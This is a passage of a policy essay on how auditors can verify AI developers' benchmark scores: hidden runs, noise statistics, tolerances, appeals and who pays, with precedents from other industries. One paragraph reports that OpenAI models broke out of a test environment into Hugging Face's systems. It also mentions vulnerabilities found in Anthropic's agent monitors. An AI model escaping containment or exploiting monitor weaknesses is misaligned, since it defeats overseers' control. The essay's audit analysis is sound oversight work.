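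An audit can be wrong for the same reasons as the result it examines. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that slightly alter a test to see whether it measures what it should. They argue that hidden details of the auditor's software can produce the audit's conclusion. When they applied their checklist to their own audit of two models on five safety benchmarks, none of the results qualified as confirmatory. The case study is small, but it is a good reason to require auditors to publish their settings and code with their verdicts.

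### Looking for runs the developer left out

A developer that ran the test ten times and published the best run can give the auditor accurate logs, genuine outputs and the right model without revealing the other nine runs. To find them, the auditor has to check records of what the company's computers were doing and interview the people who ran the tests.

Brundage and colleagues suggest several methods, including random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. They also propose compute accounting, which means tracking a company's use of computing power to check that it went where the company says. This is better suited to finding a secret training run than to finding a few extra evaluations. Nine more runs of a benchmark that costs several hundred dollars per run would be very hard to notice in the accounts of a company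 that spends billions on computing.

Looking for unreported runs is the most expensive check because it requires access to much of the company and has no natural end. An auditor who finds none still can't quite prove that none exist.

Requiring developers to register each run before it starts would be cheaper. The developer would record the model, tasks and settings in a log time-stamped by an outside party, and later add a hash of the results. Altering the results afterwards would change the hash. The developer would have to publish only the hash, so it could keep the contents confidential until an audit.

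Registration would also remove most of the effect of luck when a developer reports the best of ten runs. The developer could still practice in private to find better settings, which is legitimate if it discloses them. But the scheme works only if the developer has to report the score of every run it registers, however low.

A developer that invents its results can still compute a valid hash of them, so a hash doesn't show that a record is true. Hashes also help little once the underlying file is gone. The audit of matrix code recorded hashes of the entries it tested, but the public dataset lacks the source code from one round, so outsiders can't currently repeat those checks from public sources alone.

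### How much assurance an audit gives

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much the developer could have hidden. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They designed the levels for audits of a company's overall safety and security, so auditing a single score would involve only part of that work.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
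|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | There are no glaring problems in the system examined | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, samples of test logs, computing records and staff interviews | The company ran the sampled evaluations as it described | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | About $1 million or more |
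| AAL-3, high | Several years; access to all models and the authority to examine any process | The conclusion is highly likely to be true, and most concealment would have come to light | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

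AAL-2 is the lowest level at which auditors reproduce a sample of the company's internal evaluations and at which Brundage and colleagues expect them to detect cherry-picked results. Auditors at this level still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues don't explicitly list small hidden jobs, which would include unreported evaluation runs, until AAL-4.

In January 2026 the authors considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice, and thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year with enough investment and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. An audit of one benchmark score should cost far less than $1 million, since it doesn't have to cover the company's governance and security. But if the auditor also has to search for omitted runs, it will cost much more than the few hundred dollars in fees for a re-run.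 Before agreeing to pay for an audit, a funder needs to know which of these jobs it includes.

### Working inside the company

An auditor who works inside the company can avoid some of these problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. The evaluators would usually work in the developer's offices and would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that it merely dislikes.

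When checking a reported result, an embedded evaluator would help most by finding omitted runs. They could look through the same records as the company's own researchers and ask them why they published one run and not another. Embedding could also make re-runs easier, because a developer that won't send a confidential harness to an outsider may let an evaluator use it on the premises.

Auditors have little experience to draw on so far. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of the company Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at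 the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Neither visit was meant to check published scores, and Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks of developers' internal use of AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Whether these evaluators can examine the records behind a launch post will depend on the terms they get.

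### MLPerf's review of submitted results

MLPerf already combines several of these checks. Companies run its tests on their own systems and submit the results to MLCommons, the association that manages the benchmarks. The latest round of results for running models came out on September 16, 2026, according to AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* (2026), and included systems running large language models from Meta and DeepSeek. MLPerf mainly measures speed, but the models must also meet an accuracy target, so a company can't win with a model that is fast but inaccurate.

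MLCommons reviews results before it publishes them. Under the 2024 rules, companies submit on a Friday, and objections and audit results are due a week later. The companies respond to objections in the second week and make corrections in the third, and MLCommons publishes the results on the Wednesday of the fourth, 26 days after submission. Each company must review at least one other company's submission and can inspect all the results and code, none of which the public sees until publication.

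In speed tests of trained models, a standard program sends the questions and writes the logs, so reviewers don't have to trust companies to time themselves. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes further tests that change the random seed that sets the order of the questions, or replace the usual data with new data. If performance then drops, the company may have tuned its system to the test. *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020) reports that auditors checked every submission to the phone version of the benchmark. They built the company's app themselves, installed it on a phone reset to its factory state, and accepted the result if their own figures came within 5% of the company's.

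A company whose submission breaks the rules can usually correct it. If the review committee rejects the correction, it can ask for the result to be withdrawn or moved to the "open" division, where the rules are looser and results are not directly comparable. The committee may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2%. After publication, any member of MLCommons can still object. A committee screens the complaint and, if it has merit, appoints an investigator with no conflict of interest to write a brief report that includes the company's response. The threshold for errors at this stage is a 5% loss in performance.

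The submission rules do not explain how MLCommons selects results for audit or who pays the auditors. However, competitors do much of the checking, because they must review someone else's submission to take part. In the first round of the inference benchmark in 2019, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 results from the stricter "closed" division, and MLCommons released 166. Some companies had missed a target for accuracy or speed, and others had misread the rules. Automatic checks found many of the problems, so only about three engineers had to go through the submissions.

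This would be harder with AI developers' own results. Most MLPerf submissions in the strict division use a standard model, while AI developers test secret models with their own harnesses. MLPerf also has a conflict of interest, since companies may vote on objections to their own results. The rules openly allow this as a practical consequence of having competitors on the committee. The committee's deliberations are confidential, so a company can withdraw a bad result before publication without the public learning why.

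Companies may also use the benchmarks without going through the review. In that case, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require them to disclose that the result is unverified.

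## When does a discrepancy count as a confirmed error?

Suppose the hospital's auditor re-runs the 500 tasks and the model solves 330, or 66%, instead of the reported 70%. The auditor has to work out how often chance alone would produce a gap this large before calling it an error.

### Why two honest runs differ

A language model normally picks each token partly at random. In theory, a temperature of zero removes the randomness, but outputs can still vary because of small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers and groups requests. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's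 reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then diverged slightly. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug.

An auditor shouldn't lower the temperature to get a cleaner comparison, because that can change what is being measured. One model solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

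The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which is roughly how far a measured score typically falls from the model's long-run average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for tasks that a model either solves or fails:

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error of a score is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 70% on 500 tasks, this is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. The developer's run and the auditor's run both have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √(2.05² + 2.05²), or about 2.9 points. If the developer's report was accurate, the auditor would still see a drop of four points or more about 8% of the time.

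### Choosing the tolerance

If the auditor accepts gaps of up to 5 points as noise, an accurate report will fail only when chance produces a bigger drop. Five points is about 1.7 standard errors, so about 4% of accurate reports will fail. If the developer overstated the score by 8 points, the gap will average 8 points, about one standard error above the tolerance, and the auditor will detect the overstatement about 85% of the time.

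These figures count only overstatements. If the auditor also faulted reports that were more than 5 points too low, the false-finding rate would double to about 8%. The table shows how both rates change with the tolerance and the number of tasks, for a score near 70%.

| Tasks | Tolerance | False-finding rate | Detection rate for an 8-point overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 points | 32% | 78% |
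| 100 | 5 points | 22% | 68% |
| 100 | 7 points | 14% | 56% |
| 500 | 3 points | 15% | 96% |
| 500 | 5 points | 4% | 85% |
| 500 | 7 points | 1% | 63% |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 2% | more than 99% |
| 2,000 | 5 points | less than 0.1% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 7 points | close to 0% | 75% |

With a wider tolerance, auditors wrongly fault fewer accurate reports but miss more errors. Using more tasks generally reduces both kinds of mistake, but many benchmarks of AI agents are small. On a test the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, an auditor using a 5-point tolerance would wrongly fault 27% of accurate reports and miss about a third of 8-point overstatements.

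Even with a false-finding rate of 4%, much more than 4% of confirmed errors can be mistaken. Suppose auditors check 100 results, of which ten are 8 points too high and the rest are accurate. With 500 tasks and a 5-point tolerance, they will catch eight or nine of the ten and wrongly fault about four of the other 90, so nearly a third of their confirmed errors will be false. The chance of a false finding also grows with the number of scores in one audit. If an auditor checks 20 accurate scores from a system card, there is a 58% chance that at least one will fail. An auditor who checks that many should look again at the first score that fails before counting it as a confirmed error.

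### Comparing the runs task by task

The simple formula usually overstates the noise in a re-run because it treats the 500 tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool. That makes sense for a customer who wants to know how the model would do on similar work. But the auditor uses the same 500 tasks as the developer, so an easy or hard selection affects both scores equally. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions as separate quantities. *New Report*, a summary of this work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that the simple formula gives margins that are too wide for the fixed benchmark.

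One model tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 63.5% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The simple formula gives 2.2 points, twice the measured value. The median standard deviation across their experiments was 1.5 points. At that level, an auditor who allowed a 5-point tolerance would wrongly fault only about 1% of accurate reports and would catch 92% of 8-point overstatements.

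With the developer's result for each task, the auditor can estimate this noise directly. Only tasks whose results flipped between the two runs contribute to the gap, and its size depends on how many flipped in each direction. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped between two equivalent runs at temperature zero. At that rate, about 58 of the 500 tasks would flip. If the flips are due only to chance, each is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so the net change has a standard deviation of √58, or 7.6 tasks. That is 1.5 points, about half of the 2.9 from the simple formula.

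Suppose 39 of those 58 tasks went from solved to failed and 19 went from failed to solved. The net loss is 20 tasks, the same four-point gap as before, but chance would produce it less than 1% of the time instead of 8%. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared different models question by question and averaged several answers to each question. On a test with 164 questions, this reduced the smallest statistically significant gap from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

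The calculation assumes that tasks flip independently, and sometimes they don't. The tasks in *WatchPoint* belong to larger projects, and one project's score fell from 60% to 25% between equivalent runs. When Miller accounted for reading-test questions that shared a passage, the standard error tripled. Underestimating noise seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another researcher's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true noise were double what the auditor believed, the false-finding rate at a 5-point tolerance would be about 19% instead of 4%.

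Repeated runs help too. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap requires two runs on each side. A 2-point gap requires nine, and a 1-point gap requires 36. Repeats also show which tasks are unstable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. Fifteen passed every time, one failed every time and the other 16 varied. A task that passed in all of the developer's runs and failed in all of the auditor's deserves a closer look than one whose result varies between runs.

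If the developer ran its test only once, however, the auditor can't average out the luck in that run. Requiring repeated runs would help, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard already requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). Even with repeated runs, some errors are too small to confirm from scores alone. In the earlier example, publishing the best of ten runs added about 1.5 points, well within any tolerance an auditor could reasonably use.

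### Omitted settings

Suppose the auditor learns that the developer let the model take 300 turns per task instead of the benchmark's default of 100, and that this explains the whole gap. The model did solve 350 tasks, so whether the developer made an error by leaving out the limit depends on what it was supposed to disclose.

Some computing benchmarks have clear rules about this. MLCommons requires anyone comparing MLPerf results to identify differences in version, division and verified status, among other things. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which runs benchmarks for database systems, doesn't allow changes to its test kit without review. In 2021 it accused Nvidia of breaking its rules by publishing results from a modified kit, according to BigDATAwire's *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test* (2021).

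An AI auditor has much less to point to. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, describes consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Until they are established, a workable rule would be for the auditor to use the benchmark's default for any setting missing from the report. If the missing setting moves the score by more than the tolerance, the omission is an error, and the developer corrects it by adding the setting. This rule would penalize developers only for leaving out settings that matter, so they wouldn't have to list everything.

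### Faulty benchmarks and changed models

If the answer key was wrong, the auditor should score both runs with the version the developer used. The auditor should still publish the fault, and a developer that learns of it but keeps advertising the old score without a note is making a misleading claim. NIST points out that statistical estimates of how hard each question is for many models can help auditors find suspicious questions.

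This outcome is hard on the hospital. It would have learned something useful about a number it was relying on, but under a conditional cost rule it would pay for the audit because the developer made no error.

If the model has changed and the developer no longer has the original version, a re-run can't confirm that the old score was wrong. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks its method for comparing versions by first comparing two samples from the same model. If the method reports a difference between them, it isn't ready to judge two versions. The paper also sets in advance how close two results must be to count as equivalent, since failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none.

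Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Staufer and colleagues give examples of such changes, including substantial fine-tuning and new system components. The same idea could apply to developers' own scores. A score in a March launch post would be a claim about the March model, but if the developer still uses it in November to sell a much-changed product, an auditor could fairly test the November model.

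### Understating a dangerous capability

So far, an error has meant a reported score that is too high. On tests of dangerous capabilities, though, a lower score makes the model look better. For example, a developer might report that its model completes 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks, while the auditor gets 48%. For these tests, the tolerance has to limit how far the reported score can fall below the auditor's, and a developer that overstates the danger shouldn't have to pay for the audit.

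There is a good case for treating understatements as more serious than overstatements, since a customer who buys a weak coding model loses money, while a government that underestimates a cyberweapon may fail to prepare for an attack. One response is to narrow the tolerance. In the table above, narrowing it from 5 points to 3 on a 500-task test raises the detection rate from 85% to 96%, but also raises the false-finding rate from 4% to 15%. Paying for more runs would be fairer to developers because it improves both rates.

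A low score may also come from a weak test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), warns that evaluators can underestimate a model if they don't work at drawing out its abilities. The auditor should therefore start with the developer's own prompts and tools. If these give 40% again and better prompts give 48%, the reported result was accurate and the 48% comes from a new evaluation. The new result should be published, but it confirms an error only if the developer had claimed that 40% was close to the most the model could do.

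### Does intent matter?

An auditor with the stored answers can show that a model solved 338 tasks, not 350. But the auditor would need internal messages, interviews or a confession to show that somebody inflated the count deliberately. If confirming an error required proof of intent, most miscounts would go unconfirmed, and the hospital would pay for the audit even though it was right to be suspicious.

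Benchmark organizations mostly judge results rather than motives. TPC's *Policies* list several grounds for declaring a result non-compliant, and none mentions intent. One ground is that the company has already broken the same rule twice within two years, so a third violation counts even if it hardly changes the score. Repetition is much easier to prove than intent. MLPerf comes closer to judging motives, since its submitters can vote by a two-thirds majority to exclude a submission they consider deceptive.

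Making a developer pay the cost of finding its mistake is different from punishing it, and the tolerance already allows for small mistakes, so treating an honest typing mistake like fraud is less harsh than it seems. Intent is better left to whoever decides on fines or other penalties.

### A fixed percentage or a changed decision?

A fixed threshold is easy to apply, and both sides can predict the result. Some royalty contracts use 10%, and the TPC uses 2%. But the same percentage allows very different gaps for different scores. Ten percent of a 70% score is 7 points, while 10% of Astra's 4.2% hallucination rate is about 0.4 points, and an auditor would need thousands of questions to measure a gap that small. A tolerance of 5 percentage points would be too loose for Astra's rate, because it would allow a report of 2%.

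The alternative is materiality, an idea from financial reporting. An error is material if it could have changed the decision of a reasonable person who relied on the report. Suppose the hospital buys only models that score at least 65%. It would have bought the model at a true score of 70% or 66%, but not at 64%. For a dangerous capability, an error of two points could be material if it kept the model's reported score just below the level at which the developer had promised extra safeguards.

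The main difficulty is whose decision counts. After seeing the audit, a challenger could say it would never have bought a model scoring below 69%. To prevent this, the challenger should name the decision and the threshold in its request, before the auditor runs anything. Another possible test is whether the error changes a ranking, and MLPerf considers competitive ordering when deciding whether to waive a small fault. Among the leading AI models, this test could make almost any error material, because gaps can be as small as GPT-6 Astra's published 0.9-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode.

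A two-point error may be material, but an auditor who runs a noisy test once usually can't tell it from chance. It makes sense to count a gap as a confirmed error only if chance is unlikely to explain it and it is either larger than a fixed size or large enough to change a decision named in advance. The TPC combines its 2% limit with judgment. The limit doesn't protect a result if the system failed to do what the benchmark requires, or if the company broke an excessive number of rules.

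### Reply, second opinion and appeal

The auditor may have caused the discrepancy, for instance by leaving out a prompt like the one Z.ai published for GLM-5.2. A fair procedure lets the developer point out such mistakes without letting it negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues ask for the same balance in audits of whole companies. There are precedents outside AI, such as Climate Action 100+'s *Company Review and Redress Process*, which describes how companies can review and respond to preliminary assessments of their climate plans.

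For a disputed AI score, the procedure could have six steps:

1. The auditor sends the developer a confidential draft finding, with the settings, the outputs and a comparison of the two runs task by task. The auditor has fixed the tolerance and the number of runs before starting.
2. The developer replies in writing by a deadline. It can supply a missing setting, dispute the grading or show that the auditor tested the wrong version.
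3. The auditor corrects any mistakes, repeats the affected runs and answers each objection. If the gap closes because the developer has revealed a setting for the first time, the auditor withdraws the finding about the score but may still record an omission.
4. If the gap remains, a second auditor who had no part in the first check repeats it.
5. The developer or the challenger can appeal to a panel that includes neither side's competitors. The panel looks at whether the auditors followed the procedure and whether the evidence supports the finding.
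6. The panel, or the auditor if nobody appeals, publishes a final decision with the developer's reply.

The TPC follows a similar path. A company has seven days to answer a challenge, or longer if the challenger agrees. If they can't settle the matter, an advisory board hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the council of members votes on it. The board drops the case if the challenger misses the hearing, but if the company misses it, the board decides on the information it has, so a developer can't stop a challenge by staying silent. But board members may vote on cases involving their own employers, which would be hard to defend when the vote decides who pays a large bill.

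When a second auditor also runs the evaluation, requiring both auditors to find a discrepancy protects accurate developers better than averaging their scores, but it catches fewer errors. In the example with 500 tasks and a 5-point tolerance, requiring both to find a gap of more than 5 points would cut the false-finding rate from 4% to about 1%. The rate wouldn't fall further because both auditors compare their runs with the same run by the developer, which may have scored high by chance. The detection rate for an 8-point overstatement would also drop, from 85% to about 76%. Averaging the scores would give a false-finding rate of about 2% and a detection rate of about 88%.

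The final decision should also allow for an inconclusive result. On a small benchmark, a gap within the tolerance doesn't show that the developer's score was right, so the developer shouldn't be able to advertise it as confirmation.

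## How do cost rules that depend on the audit's finding work in other fields?

The conditional cost rule is easiest to follow in music royalties, where the audited figure is a sum of money. In the US, webcasters (companies that stream music online) pay royalties to an organization the regulations call the Collective, which distributes the money to performers and copyright owners. A webcaster calculates what it owes from its own records, much as an AI developer scores its own model, and the Collective can send an auditor to check.

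eCFR's *Auditing payments and distributions*, a section of US federal regulations, requires the Collective to pay for its audit of a webcaster unless the auditor finds a net underpayment of 10% or more. In that case, the webcaster pays the audit's reasonable costs as well as the missing royalties and interest. Performers and copyright owners can audit the Collective on the same terms, so the Collective pays for their audit if it has underpaid them by that much.

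### A royalty audit in dollars

Suppose a webcaster owed $1 million and the audit cost $60,000. The table compares a shortfall just below the threshold with one just above it, excluding interest.

| | Just below 10% | Just above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties the webcaster paid | $901,000 | $899,000 |
| Shortfall | $99,000 (9.9%) | $101,000 (10.1%) |
| Who pays for the audit | The Collective | The webcaster |
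| What the webcaster now owes | $99,000 | $161,000 |
| What the Collective gains after audit costs | $39,000 | $101,000 |

An extra $2,000 of underpayment adds $62,000 to the webcaster's bill. The Collective comes out ahead even when it has to pay the auditor, because it recovers the missing royalties. A hospital that challenges an AI model's score has no royalties to recover, so if the error fell just short of the threshold, the hospital would pay for the whole audit and get only information in return.

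The table calculates percentages from the amount owed, but the rule doesn't specify whether to use the amount owed or the amount paid. If the amount paid were used, $99,000 would be 11%, and the webcaster would pay for the audit in both cases. A cost rule that includes a percentage has to specify what it is a percentage of.

The rule counts only the "net" underpayment. If the webcaster underpaid by $150,000 on one channel and overpaid by $60,000 on another, the net underpayment is $90,000, or 9%, and the Collective pays for the audit. FindLaw's *Auditing payments and distributions*, a copy of the rule last updated in January 2025, lacks the word "net". Under that wording, the Collective could have argued that the $150,000 was enough by itself to make the webcaster pay.

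An older version of the rule (Copyright Royalty Board, 2010) shifted the cost only when the underpayment was "finally determined". Now the auditor's own finding is enough, although the auditor normally has to discuss tentative findings with the webcaster first. The older wording seems safer for AI evaluations, because an auditor can easily get a setting wrong and the developer may need more than one conversation to prove it.

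Cable and satellite companies that retransmit broadcasts face a more gradual rule. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Verification of a Statement of Account for secondary transmissions*, the copyright owners pay for the audit if the net underpayment is 5% or less of the royalties that the company reported. The two sides split the cost if the underpayment is more than 5% but less than 10%, and the company pays the full cost if it is 10% or more.

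The company's share of the audit cost also can't exceed the underpayment. For example, a small cable company might have reported $400,000 in royalties and underpaid by $44,000, or 11%. If the audit cost $60,000, the company would pay $44,000 and the copyright owners would pay the remaining $16,000.

### Testing products that may fail

The UK government has used a simpler rule for household appliances and other products that consume energy. Under energy-labeling regulations from 2011, as originally made, an authority could buy a product and test it. It could recover the testing costs from whoever first put the product on the market, but only if the product failed to comply. Ecodesign regulations from 2010 had nearly the same rule, in a schedule called *Warrants and testing costs*. EU law contains a similar power, which can extend to AI systems.

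The 2011 schedule, *Testing*, defines the costs broadly, including buying and disposing of the product, administration, labor and outside laboratory fees. But the authority can't recover costs "proven to have been incurred unnecessarily". That wording seems to put the burden of proof on the company.

The company can dispute the bill as well as the test. The authority has 20 days from obtaining proof of the failure to send a notice with details of the tests and a breakdown of the costs. The company then has 28 days to object, and the authority has another 20 days to decide. If the company appeals to a tribunal, it doesn't have to pay until the tribunal rules. An AI developer would need a similar way to dispute the bill, because it might accept that its score was wrong but still think the auditor had charged too much.

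### Challenges from rivals

The heating and cooling equipment industry has the closest parallel to a dispute over a benchmark score. Manufacturers publish performance ratings for their own products, and an industry body, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI), runs a voluntary program in which an independent laboratory verifies those ratings. Under AHRI's *General Operations Manual* (2025), any manufacturer in the program can challenge another's ratings. The challenger pays for selecting, shipping and testing the challenged model if it passes, and the model's manufacturer pays if it fails.

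AHRI tries to obtain two units of the model from distributors, contractors or wholesalers without warning the manufacturer. The laboratory tests one of them. If that unit fails, the manufacturer can pay for a test of the second unit, lower the rating to the measured value or stop selling the model. The manufacturer never learns who made the challenge, and the challenger learns only whether the model passed.

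The test fee is probably the smaller part of what a manufacturer loses if its model fails. The manufacturer must correct its advertising, and AHRI's public directory shows the old rating beside the lower one for two years. AHRI also immediately assigns the manufacturer a "penalty test". If AHRI can't find units elsewhere and the manufacturer doesn't supply them, the manufacturer loses the challenge automatically and AHRI removes the model from the directory.

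AHRI will also test equipment from manufacturers outside the program, but the challenger then pays even if the equipment fails, probably because those manufacturers never agreed to pay. AI developers haven't agreed to pay either, so a conditional cost rule would need a law, a purchase contract or a certification program to bind them.

### Reinspection fees

US food inspections mostly don't follow the rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can charge a food facility for a reinspection after an inspection finds a significant safety problem, but the facility doesn't pay for the inspection that found the problem.

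FDA's *Food Safety Modernization Act Domestic and Foreign Facility Reinspection* (2025) sets the reinspection rate for fiscal year 2026 at $339 an hour, or $376 if inspectors have to travel abroad. The agency's domestic inspections of food and veterinary facilities average about 45 hours, so a domestic reinspection of that length would cost about $15,300.

Companies may not be paying even this. The FDA said in the same notice that it did not intend to send invoices until it had published guidance on how firms could request a fee reduction. In 2011, it had promised to consider reductions for small businesses. *Fees under the FSMA*, the FDA's list of documents on these fees, includes no such guidance, but the list is incomplete because it also lacks the 2026 reinspection rates.

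Reinspection fees would still be useful for AI evaluations. When a developer corrects a score after an audit, the new score may also need checking. Charging the developer for this second check is easier to justify because the first has already confirmed an error. AHRI's penalty test works similarly.

### Skilled-person reviews

When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a bank, insurer or other financial firm, it can require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope and says the firm pays "in all cases", so a firm has to pay even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong. The 19 reviews completed in the 2025/26 financial year cost £47.6 million, or £2.5 million each on average.

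A conditional rule would be hard to apply to these reviews. They cover subjects such as governance, culture and controls against financial crime, and the reviewer usually has no single reported number to contradict. A reviewer will probably find something to improve at almost any large firm, so the parties would argue about which findings were bad enough to shift the cost.

The FCA instead tries to limit the burden before a review begins. It is likely to consider cost among other factors, according to its *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons*. It also normally discusses the scope, likely cost and possible alternatives with the firm, according to its *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process*.

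This developer-pays approach would suit the broad audits of AI companies that Brundage and colleagues propose, which also end in judgments about a company's practices. But if an audit checked only a single benchmark score, the developer would have to pay for it even when the score was accurate and someone else had wrongly doubted it.

### Who can ask for an audit

The royalty rules limit requests to those who are owed money, and the UK rules leave testing to public authorities. AHRI lets competitors make challenges, but a challenger must first test the disputed model at its own expense and submit the results. AHRI then decides within seven days whether to go ahead. If it does, its own contracted laboratory runs the official test, because AHRI doesn't accept private results as proof that a product has failed.

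This requirement would also work well for AI. Anyone who doubts a score on SWE-bench Verified can run the benchmark once on a public model, often for several hundred dollars, and submit the logs. The requirement would discourage frivolous requests without making challengers prove their case.

It works less well if the developer used a confidential harness. AHRI has a similar problem with equipment that needs the manufacturer's proprietary controls to run in test mode. In those cases, the challenger can submit a technical analysis with benchmark data instead of a test. Once AHRI has obtained the units, it asks the manufacturer for the means to operate them and reveals as little as possible about the challenge. A hospital could likewise submit lower scores from a public harness and leave the auditor to obtain the developer's harness.

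The royalty rules also limit how often audits can happen. The Collective can audit each webcaster only once a year, and can't audit the same year's records twice. For cable companies, the Copyright Office publishes each audit request, and other copyright owners have 30 days to join. After that, nobody can start a separate audit of the same statement.

A limit of one audit per reported result would make more sense than an annual limit, because some AI developers release several models a year. Other customers and researchers could join the hospital's request and share the risk of having to pay, as copyright owners can.

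### What shifts the cost

Two competent auditors with the same records and royalty rates should calculate the same royalty debt. When the amount depends on whether a cable company classified its broadcast signals properly, the cable rule bars the auditor from deciding that question. An auditor of AI evaluations could similarly check only whether the developer obtained the score with the harness it described, not whether the harness was fair.

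A benchmark score is an estimate, so two honest runs will usually differ. Laboratory measurements are estimates too, which makes AHRI's program a better precedent here than royalties. AHRI sets the tolerances in advance, and a manufacturer can have a second unit tested if the first one fails. If a measurement misses the rating by more than twice the tolerance, the manufacturer can also submit evidence that the laboratory set up the equipment improperly or made a measurement error. Letting AI developers submit similar evidence would be a sensible precaution, because a missing prompt can make a model look much worse than it is.

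The cable rule's middle band would also reduce the effect of noise. An AI version could charge the developer nothing for an overstatement of up to 5 percentage points, half the audit cost for 5 to 10 points and the full cost for more than 10. In the earlier example with 500 tasks and the simple noise formula, a developer with an accurate score would pay about 2% of the audit cost on average, compared with 4% under a single 5-point threshold. But a developer that overstated its score by 8 points would also pay less, about 55% on average instead of 85%.

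The royalty rules are based on underpayments because those errors harm the people who are owed money. If a webcaster paid too much, the Collective normally keeps the excess. An AI rule would have to count overstatements for some scores and understatements for others, since an overstated coding score and an understated cyberattack score both make a model look better than it is.

### Which costs count

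The UK bar on unnecessary costs fits AI evaluations well. If the auditor finds in the logs on the first afternoon that the developer counted 12 crashed programs as solved, the auditor doesn't need to re-run the benchmark ten times to confirm the miscount. The developer should pay for the afternoon's work but not for the ten runs. Auditors could make disputes over which costs were necessary easier to settle by recording why each further step is needed before taking it.

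A challenger may have to bear some costs even if it is right. AHRI's list of fees that move to the losing side does not include the challenger's preliminary test. Under a similar rule for AI, if the hospital's challenge succeeded, the hospital would still pay for the first run and the developer would pay only for the official audit. The hospital's loss would be small if the benchmark was cheap to run, but it could be substantial if the hospital had to hire an engineer for several weeks.

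The cable rule's cap does not work for AI evaluations, because a four-point overstatement has no obvious dollar value. The hospital's loss would depend on what it used the model for, and calculating that loss could cost more than the audit.

Fixed prices would be a more practical limit. AHRI charges the same fees for a challenge as for its regularly scheduled tests, and the FDA publishes an hourly rate for reinspections. AI auditors could publish a price for checking the logs and re-running each common benchmark. An open-ended job, such as looking for runs the developer left out, would need a separate budget that the parties or a public body approved in advance.

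### Who puts up the money

Even when the audit's finding decides who pays in the end, someone has to pay the auditor before the result is known. In cable audits, the copyright owners pay first. The auditor sends them an itemized statement every month, with a copy to the cable company. If the company owes a share, it generally has 60 days from the final report to reimburse the owners. Monthly statements would also be useful in AI audits, since a developer could object to a growing bill before it became very large.

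The cable rule also gives the company a reason to pay its share of the audit, because the company can use the official procedure for correcting an underpayment only after it has reimbursed the copyright owners. A public register of AI evaluation results could similarly mark a score as disputed until the developer has corrected it and paid the auditor.

AHRI requires payment before it tests. A manufacturer with its own laboratory can manage this, but a similar rule for AI could keep hospitals and academics from bringing challenges. Even a researcher who was almost certain that a score was wrong might be unable to advance $100,000 for several months. A public body or pooled fund could pay the auditor at the start and recover the money from the losing side, though it would sometimes lose that money because the challenger couldn't pay.

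### When one result out of many is wrong

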